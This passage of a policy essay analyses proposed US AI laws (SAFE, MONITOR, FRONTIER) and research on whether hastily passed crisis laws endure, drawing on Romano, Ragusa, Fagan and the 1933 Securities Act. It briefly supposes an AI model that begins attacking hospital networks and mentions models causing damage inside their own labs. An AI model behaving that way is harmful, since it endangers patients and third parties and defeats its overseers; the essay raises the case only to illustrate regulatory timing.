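The SAFE draft has the widest reach. It would require tests before a company used a model internally as well as before it sold one, which matters because a model can do damage inside the laboratory that built it. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, limit how fast a company's models become more capable or how much the company puts into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

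Hashim, who supports such laws, calls SAFE the strongest of the three. A critic could read the same list as giving one office very broad power. The Radio Commission's broad 1927 mandate lasted, but that commission was handing out scarce frequencies. Asking a court to accept a limit on the growth of a company's products would be more unusual, and companies would have strong reasons to sue.

MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so inaction by the regulator would prevent a release, whereas under a blocking power like FRONTIER's it would allow one. An administration that disliked MONITOR could still approve every model submitted to it.

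### The SAFE draft's two start dates

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. The sponsors describe the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

If the next Congress passed the draft and the President signed it on 1 March 2027, the Secretary could order a developer to stop a model that began attacking hospital networks that April. Most of the duties that might have led to the problem's discovery earlier would begin on 1 September 2028. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely largely on what companies disclosed voluntarily or under state law, and on what officials could find out for themselves.

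The delay has an obvious justification, since a new regulator has to hire evaluators and write standards before anyone can comply, and companies need time to prepare. The first rule under the children's privacy law of 1998 also took effect 18 months after the President signed the statute. FOSTA gave websites no time to prepare, and some closed lawful services within days. Hashim still calls the wait the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI. That seems right, because models that nobody has built yet could be released and retired before the testing starts.

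SAFE also carries a political risk, as the TikTok law shows. If the President signed it after 20 July 2027, its main duties would begin under his successor. Until then, only the emergency power would be in operation, and it would belong to a Commerce Secretary answerable to a President who called the danger a hoax. If the liability clause lets injured people sue for themselves, it is the best protection against an official who does nothing.

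Hashim and colleagues give no start dates for MONITOR or the revised FRONTIER Act, and mention no sunset clause in any of the three bills. AI changes quickly, and without an expiry date, opponents of updating the law would need only to block a bill to keep outdated rules in force, as they did with the 1986 rule on old email.

### How much text existed in September

Members who stayed in September would have had an existing draft to work from. Obernolte and Trahan had published a 269-page draft in early June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then took comments and rewrote it. Representative Scott Peters, who had backed the first draft so that members could improve it, said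 that "process worked", as quoted in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

The July version was a full statutory text with definitions and thresholds. It covered any developer that had trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

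The bill required every covered developer to report on its models and on incidents. Larger developers, those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also had to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit each year. An online analysis, *Congress moves at tech pace*, called the bill "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power. The bill had also narrowed its override of state law to three functions.

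When 107 members signed the letter, the bill's text was eight weeks old and its first draft was fifteen weeks old. That was much more preparation than the House had for the Protect America Act, but much less than the FTC gave the Do Not Call rule. If Johnson meant that no serious bill existed, he was wrong.

He was closer to right that nobody had settled what it should contain. Within three months all of the following had changed:

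- Trahan's own revised bill no longer overrode stronger state laws, and neither did the other two.
- The most ambitious bills had moved from auditing companies' safety frameworks to testing the models themselves against government standards, or licensing them.
- Automated AI research had become a subject of regulation in the SAFE draft.
- Obernolte, the Republican who had made FRONTIER bipartisan, was not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

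The elections explain part of this shift, since they strengthened the members who wanted tougher rules. Companies' conduct and the public mood probably explain some of the rest. If the House had voted in September, the text then available would have included a term on state law that its lead Democratic sponsor dropped before Christmas. The signers would have had to accept that term or amend it on the floor, and amending it could have lost them Obernolte's support.

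The sponsors of the December bills will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, and any bill the Democratic majorities pass will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Supporters of a September vote can still reasonably argue that audits, incident reports and an emergency power would be law by now, and that Congress could have added tests and standards later. According to Roll Call, the bill would have overridden state law for three years, so the override would have ended in 2029 unless the companies persuaded Congress to renew it.

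## What studies of many statutes say about speed and survival

Supporters of a September vote on AI assumed that Congress would return to a first law and strengthen it later. Congress has passed too few technology laws in a hurry to show whether it usually does this, but researchers have studied much larger collections of statutes. None of these studies directly tests whether laws passed quickly last as long as laws passed slowly. One measured how long thousands of laws took to pass but did not track what happened to them afterward, and the others followed laws for decades but did not measure how quickly they passed.

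### Crisis laws pass faster and run longer

Von Laer's (2017) dissertation in political economy, *Patterns of Lawmaking*, studied 11,584 laws that Congress passed over more than four decades. Congress enacted laws more quickly during crises, and those laws were longer, even though longer texts take more time to write and debate. Von Laer argues that voters demand action and members respond with "Christmas tree laws", to which each member adds a favourite proposal. Interest groups mostly react to events because they cannot keep up with the pace. Agency officials have more influence because they help design the laws and then interpret them.

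A collection this large must include many routine laws, so the result depends on how well von Laer separated crisis laws from the rest. A law's length is also a poor guide to any one provision. Congress passed both the CLOUD Act and the Do Not Call law very quickly, but the CLOUD Act was part of a spending bill that was one of the longest laws of its time, while the Do Not Call law was one of the shortest.

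### Amendment, repeal and the end of programmes

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, treat a significant law as durable until Congress amends it. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified coalitions, which can write in their preferences and protect them from later change. They add in their project report, on the grants website Grantome, that Congress amends laws sooner if they were passed under divided government, when no single party held the presidency and both chambers.

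But an amendment can strengthen a law as easily as weaken it. By this measure, Congress ended the original Do Not Call bargain in 2008 when it made registrations permanent. The 180-day email rule of 1986 would count as durable because Congress failed to fix it.

LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) describes a study of repeal by the political scientist Jordan Ragusa, who tracked landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and recorded when Congress repealed at least one provision. The risk rose for about ten years after enactment and then fell steadily. Ragusa also found that laws from periods of divided government lasted longer when tracked for long enough. This finding and Maltzman and Shipan's could both be true despite the apparent contradiction, because a compromise may need frequent adjustment and still give neither party a reason to repeal it.

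Measuring durability by whether any provision is repealed makes large laws look fragile. In 2010 Ragusa expected Republicans to gain at least one chamber of Congress and estimated a 52 to 59 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of that year's health care law. The estimate was that high largely because the law had roughly 1,300 provisions. In April 2011 Congress did repeal one, a rule about tax forms, but the law itself is still in force.

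Ragusa and Nate Birkhead then searched historical newspapers and reference books for major repeals, and *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* reported 89 between 1877 and 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals were most likely when a united majority had just taken over after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1995. Congress repealed the Willis-Graham merger exemption in February 1996, which fits that timing but not the partisan explanation, since most members of both parties voted for the bill.

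Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies*, a study of sixty years of bills, finds that repeals were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals. It also finds little evidence that members used repeals to fix defective laws, which should discourage anyone who expects Congress to fix a bad AI law.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes that began between 1971 and 2003, rather than statutes. They found that a programme was more likely to end the further the party balance in Congress moved from that of the Congress that created it. But most programmes need money every year, so Congress can end one by not funding it. It cannot do that to a rule of conduct such as COPPA's ban on collecting children's data without a parent's consent.

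None of these scholars uses the speed of passage to explain survival, and they mostly look at what Congress later does to a law. If a law survives as long as Congress doesn't repeal it, COPA has survived for 28 years, although courts blocked it before anyone could enforce it. The TikTok law also survived 2025, although the government refused to apply it. Judges, officials or new technology caused most of the failures among hurried technology laws, and those failures don't show up in a count of repeals.

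### Romano's iron law

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that hasty legislation after a financial crisis does lasting damage. Romano describes a sequence that tends to repeat. A crisis puts finance at the top of the agenda, and members of Congress who want to be re-elected need to be seen acting. They legislate before anyone understands what went wrong. Because they need text quickly, they take proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for unrelated problems. The law then stays in place, and the next crisis adds another.

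The law stays in force partly because repeal is at least as hard to pass as a new bill, and partly because members regard the subject as finished. Regulated firms may also come to like the rules. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano 2024) quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, as saying that regulation sometimes acted as "a bit of a moat around our business" because newcomers found it hard to comply.

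Romano's examples of slow repair come from corporate law as well as banking. Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals at several large companies, required auditors to vouch for companies' internal controls. Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest firms from that requirement.

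Romano argues that handing the details to agencies did not solve the problem. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the 848-page response to the global financial crisis, required 400 new rules, and by its first anniversary agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Romano suspects that members delegate so that they can blame the agency if the policy fails. Even long preparation did not always help. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) worked for well over a decade on a rule about shareholders' power to nominate directors, but an appeals court struck it down because the agency had not properly weighed the costs and benefits.

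Romano proposes putting a sunset clause in every such law, with a review before it expires. She also argues that agencies should be allowed to grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale.

A ready-made draft is an advantage only if somebody has tested it against the problem at hand. Romano treats such drafts as a warning sign, but the Do Not Call law worked because its text was ready and the FTC had written its rule to stop the same calls that Congress wanted to stop. Sarbanes-Oxley's rules on auditors had also circulated for years, but Romano found little research showing that they would prevent audit failures. The Justice Department's draft of the PATRIOT Act mixed older requests with responses to the attacks.

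### The test on 25 banking laws

In 2024 Romano tested part of the argument on 25 laws enacted between 1927 and 2010, taken from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's list of the most important banking statutes. Congress passed ten of them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end, and fifteen at other times. Those crisis periods cover 21 of the 84 years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often in them as in other years.

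Romano then counted the words and phrases that impose a duty or a ban ("shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required"). Crisis laws averaged 1,220 of them, compared with 339 in the other laws. Crisis laws also had almost three times as many conditional words, such as "if", "except" and "unless", which Romano uses as a sign of complexity. Congress did not give agencies reliably more discretion in crisis laws than in the others.

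The result is suggestive but fragile. Romano's test on the binding words checked for a difference in only one direction and found a probability of about 3.5 percent that chance alone would produce so large a gap. Testing for a difference in either direction would double the probability to about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit. A single huge statute such as Dodd-Frank can also raise an average of ten statutes, and one of the three crises had a much weaker effect than the others.

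The comparison measures neither speed nor survival. Six of the ten crisis laws are tied to the collapse of savings and loan institutions, which economists date from 1984 to 1991. A law that Congress debated for several years in that period would still count as crisis-driven.

Romano's follow-up paper, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, comes closer to measuring haste. Congress often held no hearing on crisis banking bills. Large, cohesive House majorities passed them, often on party-line votes, under rules that limited amendments. Other important banking laws usually reached the floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement. House leaders also limited amendments to three technology bills, FOSTA, the TikTok bill and the Take It Down Act, but large majorities of both parties voted for them.

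### Too much law or too little?

Peter Conti-Brown and Brian Feinstein studied how Congress made seven major financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the pandemic relief law of 2020, and concluded that financial law is not mainly a panicked response to crises. Crises prompted some of the laws, but a close election or a merger between giant banks could also lead Congress to act. Advocates rarely got a plan through without large changes, because they had to build a temporary coalition whose members wanted different things. If they are right, bargaining supplies some of the deliberation that Romano thinks hasty lawmaking lacks.

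Seven chosen cases cannot show how often that happens. Gould and Van Loo (2025) add in *Legislating for the Future* that the cases include laws from eras when Congress worked quite differently, one law that loosened bank rules, and one that mainly spent money. Laws that loosen rules or spend money are easier to pass than laws that impose new duties on powerful firms.

Gould and Van Loo share much of Romano's picture of Congress but fear the opposite mistake, that Congress will tend to pass too little law against future harms, including those from biotechnology, climate change and AI. The costs of preventive law fall on a few large firms, which can organise against it. The benefits are spread thinly, come years later and are hard to see because the crisis never happens. A disaster briefly removes these obstacles, and Von Laer's finding that interest groups cannot keep up during a crisis helps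 explain why.

Congress should use such moments, they argue, to go further than seems necessary, because later Congresses will probably do less than they should. They recommend:

- triggers that update a law automatically as conditions change;
- broad agency powers that explicitly cover threats nobody foresaw;
- minimum standards that agencies can raise but not lower;
- enforcement by states and private parties as well as federal agencies.

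This advice is hard to reconcile with a sunset clause. The review Romano wants would probably come after the public had lost interest but while the regulated firms were still paying attention. In 2018, eight years after Dodd-Frank, Congress loosened the Act's rules for all but the largest banks. Midsized banks had lobbied for the change, and some Democrats joined the Republican majority in voting for it. This supports Gould and Van Loo's fear about erosion and counts against the strongest version of the iron law, that crisis rules only accumulate.

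The choice between Romano's advice and Gould and Van Loo's depends on which mistake would do more harm. A useless auditing rule wastes money every year until Congress repeals it, and firms can document the waste, so Romano's advice suits that kind of mistake. A missing safeguard may do no harm for twenty years and then a great deal at once. Gould and Van Loo's advice suits harms that nobody could reverse.

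### The Securities Act of 1933

Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 in an extraordinary session, and the Act is still in force. President Franklin Roosevelt called Congress back on 9 March to deal with failing banks, and on 29 March he asked it to regulate the sale of new stocks and bonds. A House committee disliked the first draft, so in April a new team, including the law professor James Landis and the lawyer Benjamin Cohen, wrote another over a weekend. Roosevelt signed the Act on 27 May, 59 days after his request.

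Writing the draft in a weekend was less reckless than it sounds, because the drafters borrowed from British company law, American states had regulated share sales since 1911, and a Senate committee had been investigating Wall Street for a year. The Act followed the request very quickly, but it was slow as a response to the stock market crash three and a half years earlier.

The Securities Act of 1933 requires companies that sell securities to the public to register them and disclose their finances, and it lets buyers sue over false statements. In June 1934 Congress created the SEC to run the Act and softened its liability clauses. Congress has amended the Act many times since, but its core remains. The Act has no sunset clause, and its open wording has helped it last. It covers any "investment contract", a phrase the Supreme Court applied in 1946 to plots in an orange grove and a federal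 judge applied in 2020 to digital tokens from the messaging company Telegram.

The Act's benefits are less certain. In 1964 the economist George Stigler found that buyers of new shares had done about as badly against the market after the Second World War as in the 1920s, though their results varied less in the later period. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman disputed his calculations that year.

The Act only partly fits the iron law. As Romano would predict, it followed a crash, added regulation and proved hard to remove. But although it was drafted in one weekend, it has needed no rescue, and few people now call for its repeal. Romano's test could not have shown this because it covered only banking laws. Other measures passed in the same session did worse.

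| Law | Signed in 1933 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Agricultural Adjustment Act | 12 May | The Supreme Court struck down its central tax in January 1936 |
| Securities Act | 27 May | In force, with many amendments |
| Banking Act | 16 June | Federal deposit insurance survives; Congress repealed the separation of ordinary banks from investment banks in 1999 |
| National Industrial Recovery Act | 16 June | The Supreme Court struck down its main part in May 1935 |

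Roosevelt signed all four within five weeks, so speed cannot account for the differences. The Recovery Act let industries write codes of conduct that the President could make binding, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had given away its lawmaking power without setting a standard. The Securities Act, by contrast, specified what companies had to disclose. What each law tried to do mattered more in court than how quickly Congress wrote it, as with the internet laws of 1996 and 1998.

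A long debate does not always mean close scrutiny. *Congressional Health, Congressional Failure* (Ives, 2018) compares the Congress of 1933 with two earlier ones. The Senate of 1933 debated banking reform on 9 March, for a week in May and again on 13 June. In 1854 senators spent more than a month on the Kansas-Nebraska Act, which opened western territories to slavery, but Ives considers that Congress the low point because members used the debate to express positions instead of deliberating.

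### Why emergency measures stay

A law can also last because the emergency gave some people an interest in keeping it. In the Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking*, the economic historian Robert Higgs argues that formal changes tend to become entrenched however hastily Congress and the President made them. He argues more broadly that government grows in each emergency and never fully shrinks back, because agencies and beneficiaries defend the new arrangements and the public gets used to them.

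Ragusa and Birkhead's data don't fit Higgs's account for war measures, which Congress has often repealed soon after the war. Congress gave the telephone lines back to their owners within a year of the armistice of 1918. A war usually has a recognised end, after which the original reason for a law seems out of date. Terrorism, online abuse and dangerous software have no such end, so Higgs's account probably fits them better than it fits wars.

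Law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule compared the responses to the attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. They think expecting Congress to deliberate in an emergency is unrealistic. In both cases the administration asked for sweeping power, members bargained briefly, and Congress granted most of it. Courts became involved later and intervened little.

The events of 2008 support this account. In its first proposal, which was three pages long, the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy troubled mortgage assets and sought to bar courts from reviewing its decisions. The House rejected a longer bill on 29 September, then passed a revised one four days later, with oversight bodies and some court review. The Treasury used much of the money to buy shares in banks, which the law's broad wording allowed. But the law is a poor example of permanence, because the Treasury's power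 to make new commitments under it ended in October 2010.

If Posner and Vermeule are right, more days in session would do little in a true emergency, because members would spend them deciding how much power to hand over. Their argument fits the PATRIOT Act and the Protect America Act, but not September 2026, when the President wanted no new power and the request for a law came from the House minority.

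### What expiry dates do

Congress has passed temporary laws since 1789, when it set its first substantive law to expire after about six years. It has passed them more often since the 1960s.

Frank Fagan's thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, recounts that campaigners in the late 1970s promoted sunset clauses as a way to shrink the federal government, but legislators renewed most of the laws when they came due. Fagan argues that expiry dates now make laws easier to pass and renew. Opponents put up less resistance to a temporary law because their loss would last only a few years, and people may grow used to obeying it in the meantime, which makes each renewal easier. Fagan tested this theory on 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009) and found "qualified support". Because the bills come from a single Congress, they can help explain when members choose expiry dates but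 not what happens when those dates arrive.

An expiry date can also prompt companies to give Congress information. Fagan's example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which promised federal help with insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Insurers who wanted it extended had to explain why they still needed it. Congress renewed the Act in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, the third time after a twelve-day lapse. Companies that dislike a law have an incentive to stay quiet, since they need only wait for it to expire.

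Another difficulty, according to Maltzman and Shipan's project report, is that firms will not invest in complying with a law they expect to disappear. If Congress required AI developers to build testing departments under a law that expired after three years, Fagan's theory suggests that they might come to see testing as normal. But a developer that expected the law to lapse might hire temporary contractors instead of building a department. Which outcome is more likely probably depends on how likely renewal looks, so a sunset clause works least well when Congress is closely divided.

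In *Legislating Crisis*, Kamin (2017) offers a modest defence of deadlines that Congress sets for itself, because they can enforce bargains and make negotiators turn up at the same time. Missing a deadline has to hurt enough to make members act, but should hurt no more than that. Kamin therefore thinks the federal debt limit is a bad device, because a breach could do enormous economic damage, but that the threat of a government shutdown is probably worth the harm it causes. The June 2026 deadline for section 702 was too weak. Members knew that the surveillance could continue until March 2027, so they let the date pass and went home.

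### From banking to technology

The findings about Congress itself apply best to technology law, because repealing or repairing a technology law takes the same votes as repealing a banking law, and members have the same reasons to move on. Ragusa's ten-year pattern is a rough guide to when repeal is more likely. FOSTA, the TikTok law and the Take It Down Act are still in that period, and COPPA is well past it, but senators introduced their bill to end Section 230 when the law was almost thirty years old.

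Romano's claim that crisis laws always add regulation does not hold for technology law. Section 230, passed in response to a court ruling, took liability away from websites, and the PATRIOT Act and the Protect America Act loosened limits on the government. Technology shocks also do not reliably produce laws. Romano found that Congress legislated after all three modern banking crises, but decades of data breaches have not produced a general privacy law, and the warnings of September 2026 had produced no AI law by December. The book *Policy Shock*, which compares how industrial democracies respond to major crises, also finds that responses vary widely, from gestures that disguise inaction to the reorganisation of government. So far, Gould and Van Loo's worry about too little law describes AI better than Romano's claim does.

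Courts are more likely to strike down technology laws than banking laws. Judges review banking laws lightly because they mostly govern what firms do with money, but many internet laws govern what people can publish or see. Survival rates for financial laws would therefore overstate the chance that a ban on online content would last. These rates are a better guide for rules on testing AI models and reporting accidents, although developers might still claim that compulsory reports violate their freedom of speech.

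Banking also had experienced federal regulators long before the 2008 crisis. They could start work on a new statute at once and soften its mistakes through their own rules. An AI regulator would have to hire its first staff after the law passed, so the length of any sunset clause matters. Most duties in the SAFE AI draft would begin 18 months after enactment. With a three-year limit, half the law's life would be over before the first mandatory tests, and members would have to start on renewal with perhaps a year of results.
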